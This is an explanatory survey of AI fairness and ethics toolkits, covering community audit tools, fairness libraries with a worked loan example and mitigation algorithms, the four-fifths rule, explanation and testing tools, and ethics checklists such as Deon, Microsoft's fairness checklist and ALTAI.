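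A toolkit meant for use anywhere can't specify whom a particular team should invite, but it could include a method for deciding. Wong and colleagues suggest stakeholder mapping, an established technique in the design of computer systems for identifying the people a system may affect. They also recommend showing teams how to explain technical results, such as fairness metrics, to people without technical training.

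### The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is for residents and campaigners who want to question a technology that their government uses or plans to use. It has four printable parts: a flowchart, a questionnaire, a worksheet and a map of how an automated system fits together. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains the parts and how the team made them.

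The toolkit comes from Seattle, which in 2013 passed the first city ordinance on surveillance technology in the United States. The city strengthened the ordinance in 2017 after a campaign by the Washington branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The new version required the city to list its surveillance technologies, report on each one and take public comments before the council decided whether to approve it. Residents could ask questions during this process, and local civil rights groups wanted material to prepare their members for it.

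They first needed a way to recognise AI. In earlier research, members of the team had found that non-specialists often didn't regard a technology as AI even when it carried a risk of algorithmic bias. The team had previously favoured the OECD's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. For the toolkit, they used the term "automated decision system" and wrote a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, including these:

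1. Does the technology record input data or do something in response to it?
2. Does it make guesses, predictions or suggestions, or help people make them?
3. Does it find patterns in data, or identify people, places, actions or traits?
4. Does it use other recorded data, such as maps, government statistics or social media profiles?

A program that uses crime statistics to suggest where police should patrol would get a yes to all four questions, so it is probably an automated decision system. An ordinary security camera records data but predicts nothing, so it would probably be classified only as a surveillance tool. The team made the flowchart's answers tentative because they wanted people to think about borderline cases, including some uses of Microsoft Excel. They also avoided asking whether a machine can "see", as another well-known flowchart does, because comparing machines with humans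 encourages people to count only sophisticated technologies as AI.

Once residents have identified a system, they can use the questionnaire to ask officials and vendors about it. Some questions deal with errors, such as whether anyone other than the manufacturer has tested the system's accuracy, how it will perform where the city plans to use it, and how its operators learn to recognise mistakes. Others deal with injustice that can occur even when the system works as intended, such as how the data was checked for the effects of racial profiling and what stops the city from using the system for other purposes. If officials can't answer, the questionnaire hints that the city may not need the technology and could reject it.

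The worksheet helps residents research one system. They write down what the vendor, the government and other sources say about it, then compare its intended uses with possible misuses. Keeping the sources separate is useful because vendors often exaggerate what their products can do, and governments tend to emphasise the benefits.

### How community groups shaped it

The team designed the toolkit between March 2019 and March 2020 with the ACLU branch and two other civil rights groups: Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, and the Council on American-Islamic Relations of Washington, which defends the rights of American Muslims. The team originally planned to help city government find and audit its algorithms. After early conversations with these partners, it decided to make something for community organisers instead.

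The researchers also paid three panels of activists to criticise drafts. One panel worked on race and social justice, another on immigrants' rights and the third on the rights of formerly incarcerated people. The panels asked for clearer and shorter material, so the team made the toolkit lighter and focused it more on harm.

The partners also influenced the questions, preferring hard ones that an official could answer. An academic might instead have wanted to expose contradictions that no official could resolve, such as the tension between making face recognition equally accurate for everyone and having less surveillance. The team dropped a checklist that would have led people to rate a system as low, medium or high risk, and chose not to argue for any particular policy, such as a ban on face recognition. This let community groups reach their own conclusions.

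Some of these choices make the toolkit harder to use elsewhere. The team cut back its questions on privacy and data security partly because Seattle already had policies on them, so a group in a city without such policies would need to add its own questions. The questions also depend on officials being willing or obliged to respond, and many places have nothing like Seattle's ordinance. The team tested the toolkit with screen readers for blind and low-vision users, but language is still a barrier because the team couldn't find money for translation, even though immigrants' rights activists had helped to shape the toolkit.

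### Other toolkits for advocates and the public

The Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit, published by the nonprofit AI Now, is a guide for legal and policy advocates, whereas the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit assumes no specialist training. AI Now has also published a method for algorithmic impact assessment which, according to Crockett and colleagues, is meant to help affected communities test claims about a system and decide whether its use is acceptable.

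The Digital Impact Toolkit comes from Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab and contains checklists, worksheets and reading materials. It is written for civil society organisations, such as charities, rather than for individual members of the public.

The UnBias Fairness Toolkit (2018), which is not in the 27-toolkit sample, came from a project that Krafft and colleagues describe as an effort to help the public, especially young people, understand algorithmic bias. Kuehnert and colleagues include it among their 82 validated tools and list it as being for both designers and impacted communities. That makes it unusual, since they found few tools that bring together the people who make a system and the people it affects.

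There is little evidence that campaigns have used any of these four toolkits. Wong and colleagues' test for signs of use was loose, and they name no campaign that used AI Now's or Stanford's toolkit. The validation of UnBias doesn't show that campaigners used it either.

The best evidence comes from a trial of the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit in June 2020, a month after its release. The ACLU branch led a one-hour video meeting of local civil rights organisations, whose members applied the toolkit to a tool for assessing defendants before trial, Clearview AI's face recognition app and a COVID contact tracing app. They did this easily, and most said the questionnaire was very useful for their policy work. Two people working on state-level campaigns said the material would inform their lobbying of the legislature. But the toolkit's makers were presenting it to their allies, which may have encouraged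 favourable comments, and Krafft and colleagues don't report whether either campaigner later used it.

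## What do the open-source code toolkits do?

Open-source code toolkits are for people with access to a system's data, which is needed to test the system for bias. Of the 27 toolkits in the sample, 11 have open-source code, and seven of those compare how a model treats different groups of people. Among the other four, LIME and InterpretML explain what a model does, NLP CheckList tests it with specially written sentences, and Deon's code only adds a checklist to a project.

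### A fairness check, step by step

Most fairness libraries work on tables in which each row is a person. A data scientist at a bank might use one like this:

1. Load a table of past applicants, with details such as income and the true outcome, such as whether each person repaid.
2. Name the column that divides people into groups, and the outcome that counts as favourable.
3. Run the model on applicants that it didn't see in training, and add its predictions to the table.
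4. Compute fairness metrics and compare the groups.
5. If a gap looks too large, apply a mitigation algorithm.
6. Compute the fairness metrics and the model's accuracy again, to see what the change gained and what it cost.

In the online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, one call to Fairlearn returns the selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its members who get the favourable outcome. Two more lines give the difference and ratio between the groups' rates. The call also takes the true outcomes but ignores them, because a selection rate depends only on whom the model approves.

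Choosing the groups and the metrics is harder. Bellamy and colleagues found this when they built a web demonstration of AI Fairness 360. In early versions, users had to pick a dataset, one or two attributes to check for bias, and a metric. This overwhelmed even people who knew AI well, so in the final version users pick only one of three datasets, and the site shows them five metrics at once.

### A loan example

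Suppose a bank's model has made decisions on 200 loan applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and the bank somehow knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 50 | 30 |
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 28 |
| Approved, would not repay | 5 | 2 |
| Rejected, would repay | 15 | 12 |

The bank suspects that group B is at a disadvantage, so it compares B with A.

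| Metric | Formula | Result | Value if groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | A 0.50, B 0.30 | Same for both |
| Disparate impact ratio | B's selection rate ÷ A's | 0.60 | 1 |
| Statistical parity difference | B's selection rate − A's | −0.20 | 0 |
| True positive rate | Approved repayers ÷ all repayers | A 0.75, B 0.70 | Same for both |
| Equal opportunity difference | B's true positive rate − A's | −0.05 | 0 |

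The disparate impact ratio is P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A). The equal opportunity difference is P(approved | would repay, B) − P(approved | would repay, A), so it includes only people who would repay.

The same model looks very different under these metrics. Many toolkits suggest a ratio of at least 0.8, and this model fails with 0.60. But an applicant who would repay has nearly the same chance of approval in either group. The metrics conflict mainly because fewer people in group B would repay. Even a perfect model, which approved every repayer and nobody else, would approve 60 people from A and 40 from B. Its ratio would be 0.67, so it would fail too.

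### Why no single metric is enough

A little algebra shows that the conflict is not peculiar to these numbers. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not repay but whom the model approves anyway, which is 5/40 or 0.125 for A and 2/60 or 0.033 for B. For any group:

selection rate = true positive rate × share who would repay + false positive rate × share who would not

Suppose a better model had the same true positive rate, t, and the same false positive rate, f, for both groups. The selection rates would be 0.6t + 0.4f for group A and 0.4t + 0.6f for group B, a difference of 0.2(t − f). The difference is zero only if t equals f, meaning the model approves people who won't repay at the same rate as people who will, which makes it useless to a bank. So if repayment rates differ, no useful model can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates.

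Demographic parity means equal selection rates, and equalized odds means equal true and false positive rates. Fairlearn's guide *Common fairness metrics* wrongly describes equalized odds as stricter because it also requires equal selection rates. The guide's formula for equalized odds has no such requirement, and in the loan example a useful model can't meet both criteria.

The choice therefore depends on what the bank believes about the 60 and the 40. According to Fairlearn's guide, demographic parity makes sense if the data misrepresents the world, or if it accurately describes an unjust world. For example, group B may have repaid less often because lenders charged its members more. Using equal opportunity means accepting the repayment records as they are. It also requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which a real lender rarely finds out.

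Equal selection rates can also hide careless decisions, which the guide illustrates with a passage from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. In the loan example, the bank could equalize the rates by approving 20 of the 70 rejected applicants in group B at random. Only 12 of those 70 would repay, so about 17 of the 20 new borrowers would default. The ratio would be 1.0, but about 37% of borrowers in group B would default, against 10% in group A. Many of the new borrowers would be worse off than if the bank had turned them down, and the bank would train its next model on their defaults.

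Totals can also mislead. The guide describes the University of California, Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973, when men were more likely than women to get in. Women tended to apply to the more competitive departments, and an analysis of 85 departments found bias against women in only four. Overall, the departments slightly favoured women. Dividing people into smaller groups can expose such patterns but makes the numbers less reliable. The guide's sample code has 18 people in three groups and reports the worst possible equalized odds difference, 1.0. That score depends on only three people, two in one group whom the model wrongly selected and one in another whom it correctly rejected.

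### Reducing a gap

Reweighing is one of the simplest mitigation algorithms. It leaves every training record as it is but makes some of them count for more. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group, outcome)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if repayment were unrelated to group, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose the bank trains a new model on 200 past borrowers with the same repayment figures as the applicants above. Half of the borrowers belong to group A and half of all the borrowers repaid, so if repayment were unrelated to group, A's repayers would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the data. They actually make up 0.30, so their weight is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.83.

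| Past borrowers | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| A, did not repay | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| B, repaid | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| B, did not repay | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

With these weights, both groups have a repayment rate of 50%. During training, a mistake about one of B's repayers counts one and a half times as much as a mistake about one of A's. The new model may still approve the groups at different rates because their incomes and other details can differ, so the data scientist has to measure again.

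Reweighing and data editing both happen before training. AI Fairness 360's "disparate impact remover", for example, changes values such as income so that the groups look more alike, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group.

Other algorithms work during training. One of them, adversarial debiasing, trains two models against each other. The first predicts repayment, and the second predicts each person's group from the first model's output. Training adjusts the first model so that its predictions are accurate but reveal as little as possible about a person's group. A simpler method, the prejudice remover, adds a penalty for discrimination to the quantity that training minimises.

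The remaining algorithms change a finished model's decisions. In the cases where the model is least certain, reject option classification approves people from the disadvantaged group and rejects people from the advantaged one. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer can set a different cut-off score for each group. These methods don't require retraining, and they are the only option for a bank that bought its model and can't see inside it. However, they usually treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which can be illegal. Fairlearn's guide cites a US case in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of the racial disparity in who passed. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

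Bellamy and colleagues compared AI Fairness 360's nine algorithms on three public datasets about income, credit and reoffending. They randomly split each dataset 25 times and measured accuracy and four fairness metrics each time. On the income data, reweighing made the model fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also made it much fairer but reduced accuracy significantly, and two methods that adjust error rates after training had little effect. The fairness scores varied far more between splits than accuracy did, especially on the credit dataset, which has only 1,000 records. A data scientist who runs a single split could therefore mistake random variation for an improvement.

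An algorithm can also close a gap by making one group worse off. If the bank cut group A's approvals from 50 to 37, the ratio would rise to 0.81 and pass the 0.8 threshold, but group B would get no more loans than before. Oracle changed the mitigation method in its fairness library in April 2024 to avoid this "levelling down", according to Oracle's *Release Notes*.

### How six fairness libraries compare

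The table compares six of the toolkits in the 27-toolkit sample.

| Toolkit | Computes | Shows | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Metrics for groups and for similar individuals; mitigation before, during and after training | Numbers with short explanations; charts in the web demonstration | The user can name the privileged group |
| Fairlearn | Almost any performance measure, group by group; mitigation before, during and after training | Tables and charts by group | The user will judge a gap by the harm it could do |
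| Aequitas | Ratios of selection and error rates to those of a reference group | An audit report with passes and fails; a "fairness tree" for choosing a metric | Ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 are fair |
| What-If Tool | New predictions for edited records; results at different cut-offs | Interactive charts that need little or no code | Somebody has connected a working model |
| LiFT | Metrics for training data and predictions; tests of whether gaps could be chance | Numbers from very large datasets | The team already uses Spark |
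| audit-AI | Selection-rate ratios; tests of whether gaps could be chance | Passes and fails | US hiring standards are the right ones |

These differences affect what a bank would learn about its 200 applicants. AI Fairness 360 would report a ratio of 0.60 and a difference of −0.20, where the minus sign means B has the lower rate. But if the user named the wrong group as privileged, the ratio would be 1.67, and a check for values under 0.8 would miss the problem. Fairlearn avoids this mistake by always dividing the lowest rate by the highest.

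Fairlearn's summaries of error rates can also be confusing, because the same decisions can look like a small problem by one measure and a large one by another. The equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps, 0.05 for true positives and 0.09 for false positives, so it would be 0.09. The equalized odds ratio is the smaller of two ratios, 0.93 for true positives and 0.27 for false positives, so it would be 0.27. Both false positive rates here are low, and a small gap between low rates can produce an extreme ratio.

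Aequitas would fail the model on false positives because 0.27 is outside its range, even though group B has fewer bad loans. audit-AI would fail it twice, because the ratio of approval rates is under 0.8 and because a gap this wide would appear by luck in fewer than 1 in 100 samples if the two groups had the same chance of approval.

The What-If Tool is better for examining individual cases. A loan officer could raise a rejected applicant's income on screen and see whether the prediction changes, or look up the most similar applicant the model approved. This may reveal an odd rule that an average would hide, but a few hand-picked cases can't show how common the problem is.

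Recent releases have mostly refined the older libraries. According to Fairlearn's *v0.13.0*, the October 2025 release lets users of ThresholdOptimizer allow a small gap between groups on most metrics instead of requiring exact equality. It also added a method that rewrites each person's data to conceal their group while keeping what is useful for prediction. The method comes from a 2013 paper, and AI Fairness 360 has had a version of it since 2018. According to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes*, the latest recorded release of AI Fairness 360 added FACTS, a detector that looks for subgroups whose members would find it harder than others to turn a rejection into an approval.

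Newer toolkits also do more to check overlapping groups. Suppose a bank approves 60% of older men, 40% of older women, 40% of younger men and 60% of younger women, in groups of equal size. Men and women then have the same approval rate, as do older and younger people, so checking sex and age separately would miss the differences. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) presents a Python toolkit that searches combinations of such traits and gives guarantees about its results even for smaller datasets.

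### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from US employment regulation. Under federal guidelines issued in 1978, enforcement agencies would generally see evidence of discrimination if an employer selected any race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to Californian guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for the figure, but by one account it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a statistical test, but the staff who had to enforce the guidance couldn't run one.

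Federal agencies also needed a quick way to identify the most serious cases. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. Official answers to questions about the guidelines said that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

Disparate impact, the legal idea behind the rule, is discrimination through a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. In court, the person suing has to choose a suitable population for comparison, show a disparity and link it to the policy. The employer can then argue that the policy is necessary for its business. Courts generally give the four-fifths rule less weight than tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could produce a gap. Watkins and Chen cite a case in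 which a federal court decided that satisfying the rule wasn't a sufficient defence.

In an earlier version of the paper, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to how computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a metric called "disparate impact". They describe a series of changes:

- Evidence of discrimination became the definition of it.
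- A rule about hiring and promotion became a rule about any yes-or-no decision.
- Separate comparisons for each race, sex and ethnic group became one comparison between two groups.
- The majority replaced the most successful group as the standard, although a minority sometimes does best.

Watkins and Chen then looked at seven fairness products, including commercial ones, and found that all but Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. audit-AI's documentation called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and extended it to fields outside employment. Aequitas applied it to error rates, which the original rule doesn't mention. One of the commercial products measures fairness in mortgage lending, but Watkins and Chen note that the main US fair lending regulations don't mention the rule.

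People may still use a threshold when a toolkit doesn't recommend one. Watkins and colleagues mention a data scientist who looked for a recommended threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and used the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360 instead.

The rule is also a poor statistical test. Raghavan and Kim (2026) argue in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that it often flags practices that don't deserve more scrutiny and misses others that do. If a bank approves five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.60 and the bank fails, although chance could easily explain the gap. If it approves 50% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 41% of 100,000 from another, the ratio is 0.82 and the bank passes, although chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The result can also depend on whether the user counts approvals or rejections. Approval rates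 of 90% and 80% give a passing ratio of 0.89, but the second group's rejection rate is twice the first's.

Despite these objections, the ratio is still useful. A large gap in selection rates is a good reason to investigate, and the rule was originally meant to flag such gaps. But regulators adopted a crude threshold partly because they lacked the means to do better, and a modern library can run a significance test alongside the ratio. The wording of the results is a greater danger, because a developer who sees "disparate impact: 0.85, fair" may reasonably conclude that the model is legal, which the ratio can't establish.

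Fairlearn has responded to this criticism. Its guide now has a section on misuse of the rule, recommends the paper by Watkins and colleagues, and explains that the project tries to avoid legal terms in its documentation.

### Code that explains or tests a model

A fairness metric can show that a model approves fewer people from one group, but not why. LIME addresses this by explaining individual predictions. For a rejected applicant, it makes many copies of her record with small changes, such as a higher income or a shorter job history, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that her short job history counted heavily against her while her income hardly mattered.

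LIME's makers showed how this can expose a bad model. They deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photograph, and LIME's explanations highlighted the snow. But the formula only approximates the model near one case. It can change with the choice of altered copies, and it may not hold for another applicant.

InterpretML includes LIME-style explanations, but its best-known feature is a model that doesn't need them. The Explainable Boosting Machine adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information:

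score = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(job history) + f₃(district) + …

Each f is a curve that the data scientist can plot. The model can also include terms for pairs of variables, such as income and age. The plots show exactly how the model reaches a score, so a bank could see that living in a certain district lowers an applicant's score. They can't show whether the district is a proxy for ethnicity, and someone still has to decide whether to remove the district from the model.

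NLP CheckList uses an approach taken from software testing. It has three kinds of test, which a developer might use on a model that classifies customer reviews as positive or negative. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences to check a basic skill, such as whether the model classifies "the food was not good" as negative. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one person's name with another, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a particular direction. For example, adding "I hated it" to a review should not make the model's rating more positive.

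Templates let a developer generate hundreds of such sentences quickly. Unlike a fairness metric, an invariance test doesn't need a table of data about real people or a record of the right answers. But it can only find problems that somebody thought to test for.

### What changes for text generators?

The standard fairness metrics need a favourable outcome to count, a group for each person and, in many cases, a true answer to compare with the prediction. A chatbot's reply may have none of these. If someone asks for advice about a difficult manager, there is no approval or rejection and no single correct reply, and the chatbot may not know which groups the person belongs to. Bellamy and colleagues built AI Fairness 360's metrics around labels with two values, but made it possible to add other kinds of data.

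One solution is to count how often the text has a particular feature. In March 2025, Oracle added a measure of whether a language model produces more toxic text about some groups than about others. A developer might ask a model to complete 1,000 sentences about each of two religions and have a classifier mark the toxic completions. If it marked 60 for one religion and 30 for the other, the developer could compare the two rates the same way they would compare approval rates. The result depends on the classifier, which may itself be biased, and a model can avoid toxic text about a group while still giving its members worse advice.

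UnBias-Plus, which the Vector Institute in Toronto released on 30 June 2026, checks text for biased wording. A user pastes in a passage, and a language model trained for the task marks each biased phrase, labels its type and severity, gives a reason for marking it and suggests a replacement. It also rewrites the whole passage. Vector Institute (2026) gives the example of a clinical note that reads "noncompliant patient refused medication", which the tool might change to "patient declined medication". The free web version takes up to 750 words, and a developer version lets teams check training data or another model's output. The tool works only in English and doesn't check facts.

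*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples of news writing. A separate language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results. By this measure, the larger version removed 60.6% of the bias and the smaller one 57.5%. The smaller version found more of the biased words (85% against 71%) but was worse at leaving unbiased text alone.

The test used no human judges and didn't compare the tool with an ordinary chatbot given the same instructions, so it can't show how much the special training helped. False alarms are also a serious problem. In the Vector Institute's public comparison of ten versions, six labelled unbiased articles as biased more than half the time, so an editor using one of those six would have to dismiss many of its suggestions. Radwan and colleagues recommend using the tool to assist a human reviewer, because whether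 a phrase is biased depends on its context.

Companies should also check the licence. The Vector Institute describes UnBias-Plus as open source and suggests uses in insurance and human resources. Its download page for version 0.1.5, *unbias plus*, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. But the paper, which covers version 0.1.6, lists a licence that limits use to academic bodies and the institute's sponsors and partners.

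Checking one text at a time can also miss differences between texts. *Vector Institute launches open-source AI bias detector* (McLauchlan, 2026) mentions a London School of Economics study which found that AI tools used by British councils played down women's health problems compared with men's. A summary that leaves out a woman's disability may contain no biased word for UnBias-Plus to mark. To find the omission, someone has to give the model the same case notes with the sex changed and compare the two summaries. NLP CheckList's invariance tests use the same idea.

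## What do ethics checklists contain, and how do teams use them?

An ethics checklist is a list of questions or actions that a team goes through at particular points in a project, such as before collecting data or launching a product. It is meant to keep a busy team from forgetting important steps, including measuring fairness. Unlike a fairness library, it doesn't do any measuring itself.

The idea of an ethics checklist comes from medicine and aviation. *Of Oaths and Checklists*, an O'Reilly article by Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil, gives the example of surgeons, who all know to scrub before an operation but are less likely to forget if they have to tick a box to confirm they've done it. O'Reilly's *Data's Day of Reckoning* proposes a strict version for data science, in which a team can't start the next stage of a project until it can answer yes to every question.

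Checklists have also failed in aviation and surgery. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes airline pilots who skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks. Misuse of checklists led to several crashes in the 1980s. Surgeons at first refused to use them. The researchers think structural engineering may be a better model for AI ethics. A surgical team mostly confirms known steps, whereas structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, including some that nobody may have foreseen. But there is little research on how well the engineering checklists work.

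### Deon

A developer adds Deon's checklist to a project by typing `deon -o ETHICS.md`, which creates a file containing the list in the project's folder. Deon can also add the list to an existing notebook, a file that mixes code with notes and results. DrivenData, which makes the program, recommends adding the checklist at the start of a project.

The standard list has 21 items in five sections.

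| Section | Items | Examples, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 4 | Did people give informed consent? Could the way we collect data introduce bias? |
| Data storage | 3 | Can people have their personal information removed? When will we delete the data? |
| Analysis | 5 | Have we consulted experts and affected communities? Could we reproduce the analysis later? |
| Modelling | 5 | Does the model use unfair stand-ins for traits such as race? Have we compared results across groups? |
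| Deployment | 4 | Can we switch the model off? What will we do if it harms someone? |

DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world* pairs checklist items with real cases. For the item on unfair stand-ins, it cites models that predict child abuse from information that directly measures poverty, so poor families get more scrutiny than they should. Under the same item, it lists a positive example, an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon decided not to deploy because the tool had learned to be biased against women. An earlier version of the list put the Amazon tool among the things that had gone wrong. Both classifications are fair, since the tool was biased and Amazon dropped it.

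The item on explaining a model's decisions comes with a medical example. Hospitals usually send pneumonia patients with a history of asthma to intensive care, where the treatment works well. Models trained on the results therefore rated these patients' risk of dying as low, and a hospital that trusted the prediction might have sent them home. If the developers could see how much asthma lowered the predicted risk, they might notice the mistake.

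Anyone can propose a new item, but DrivenData requires a published example of actual harm. It also rejects items that are too vague, such as "do no harm", or too specific, such as removing social security numbers from data. Requiring examples keeps speculation out of the list, but the list can't cover a new danger until it has hurt somebody and a journalist or researcher has written about it.

Ticking a box in Deon's checklist only changes the text of the file. Deon can write the standard list or a team's own list in several formats, but it has no command for reading the answers, so it would not stop a team from launching a model with every box empty. DrivenData also offers a badge for project documentation, which anyone can add without completing the list.

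### Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist

Deon's list starts with data collection, so it has no item about whether the project is a good idea. Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* starts earlier and covers more of the AI lifecycle, but deals only with fairness. Madaio et al. divide its items into six stages and suggest existing meetings where a team could go through them. The table shows what some of the items would mean for a bank's loan model.

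| Stage | When | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Early planning and product approval meetings | Ask whether the model should exist, and who would gain or lose power because of it |
| Define | Specification and design reviews | Choose fairness criteria and decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable |
| Prototype | Code reviews and go/no-go discussions | Check the criteria, then test the model with different kinds of people even if it passes |
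| Build | Code reviews and reviews before release | Repeat the checks on the production version and update its documentation |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Set up a way to handle complaints and a process for deciding when to withdraw the model |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Look for changes in who is affected, in the fairness results and in social norms |

Choosing the criteria before testing is one of the most useful features of this order. The loan model in the previous section had a poor ratio of approval rates (0.60), but its true positive rates were only five percentage points apart. A bank that saw both results first could choose the metric that made its model look fair.

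The checklist has no pass mark, and Madaio et al. warn that completing it won't guarantee fairness. They repeatedly instruct teams to change the system to reduce any harm or, if that isn't possible, to document why and consider stopping. The suggestion to consider abandoning development appears 12 times, and the last stage has three suggestions to consider withdrawing a system already in use. But a team only has to consider these options, and can carry on after writing down its reasons.

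### How practitioners shaped the fairness checklist

Few ethics checklists had involved practitioners in their design, so Madaio and colleagues developed theirs with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The participants worked on 37 separate products, services or consulting projects. Fifteen were product or program managers and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The others included designers, software engineers and consultants.

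The work had five steps:

1. The researchers interviewed 14 people about how they dealt with fairness. They showed them a surgical checklist, but not one for AI.
2. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at Microsoft drafted a checklist based on existing lists and research.
3. In eight workshops, 19 people put notes on items they wanted to change, and coloured dots on items that would be particularly easy or difficult.
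4. The researchers revised the list and drew storyboards, which are short comic strips, of teams using it well or badly.
5. They showed the list and the storyboards to 21 people in 19 more workshops, then revised the list again.

Most participants had no formal process for dealing with fairness. An engineer might happen to notice a problem and mention it to a colleague in the hallway. Raising problems could also make someone unpopular. One participant described being "this annoying squeaky wheel", and some worried that speaking up would hurt their careers.

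The participants welcomed the idea of a checklist overall, but they expected it to fail under certain conditions:

- **People treat it as a compliance form.** One participant remembered colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was secure.
- **It sets numerical targets.** Teams could find ways to meet the numbers without making a system fairer.
- **It doesn't fit the team's normal work.** When time is short, teams first drop whatever isn't part of an official process.
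- **Leaders don't support it.** Managers find it hard to justify time spent on fairness if their bosses judge them on other measures.
- **Teams don't get enough help.** Many participants wanted examples, templates and advice on how to carry out the items.

Consulting the people a system may affect seemed especially hard, as did monitoring fairness after launch. Teams typically monitored things like revenue and speed instead. The researchers kept both tasks in the checklist anyway, partly to encourage organisations to change.

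The participants weren't using the draft on a real project, so these results are predictions. All 48 were practitioners. Teams using the finished checklist are supposed to consult affected communities at most stages, but no members of those communities took part in the workshops. They might have wanted different items or a stronger rule about when to stop.

### How teams adapt a checklist

Both Deon and the fairness checklist come with advice to customise them. For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations to find out what this involves. They asked each person to adapt the fairness checklist to their own work while thinking aloud. The participants also drew storyboards of how their teams had used such a list or would use it. Only four had used an AI ethics checklist before; three had used the fairness checklist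 and one had used Deon. The study therefore relies on a few people's memories and on what the others thought they would do.

A data science manager who worked on healthcare described the most complete process. At the start of a project, the manager's team took a standard list and added items for its field, such as protecting information covered by US health privacy law. The team did this either in a half-day planning meeting or in a separate meeting.

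Others wanted to change the list's structure. A product manager asked whether a team could skip stages that didn't apply. A policy adviser wanted to group the items by theme instead of by the six stages, because some questions would come up at different times in different projects. The adviser also preferred adding fairness questions to existing privacy reviews, since employees were tired of new reviews. This may make a checklist more acceptable, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could end up being treated as a minor part of privacy.

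Several participants wanted to add the items to their teams' existing project management software. This software works best for tasks that a team finishes once. Fairness items don't fit it as well, because a team may need to return to the same question after every major change to a model.

Turning broad items into tasks was harder. The policy adviser loved the item about who gains or loses power, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" A bank might turn that item into a task, such as listing the decisions that loan officers will no longer make, then interviewing some officers and applicants about the change. A manager could assign that task and set a deadline, but the task is narrower than the original question and might miss the power the bank would give to the company supplying the model.

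Customising a checklist also lets teams delete inconvenient items. DrivenData encourages teams to remove items that aren't relevant, and the Microsoft researchers expect them to do the same. Neither gives a rule for telling an irrelevant item from an inconvenient one. A team that finds it hard to consult affected communities, for example, could decide that consultation doesn't apply to its product.

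Participants mostly expected project, program or product managers, who already handled other compliance work, to adapt the list with help from data scientists. But many didn't know who should decide whether an item was complete, or whether a bad result should stop a launch. One product manager wanted an adviser trained in responsible AI to review and approve the answers.

### ALTAI, the European Union's checklist

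The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is the closest thing the European Union has to an official ethics checklist. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), an independent group of 52 people that the European Commission set up in 2018, wrote it to put the group's ethics guidelines into practice. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, more than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of an early version, and the group presented the final list on 17 July 2020.

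The questions fall under seven requirements, which AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* breaks down into topics.

| Requirement | Topics include |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human control |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, backup plans, accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality, access to data |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanations, communication |
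| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on democracy |
| Accountability | Audits, trade-offs, redress for people harmed |

Many of the questions begin with "Did you" or "Could the AI system". Under accuracy, for example, an organisation has to say whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences and whether it has taken steps to monitor accuracy. After the trial, the group shortened the list, made the questions easier to understand, let users skip some, and separated legal obligations from recommendations.

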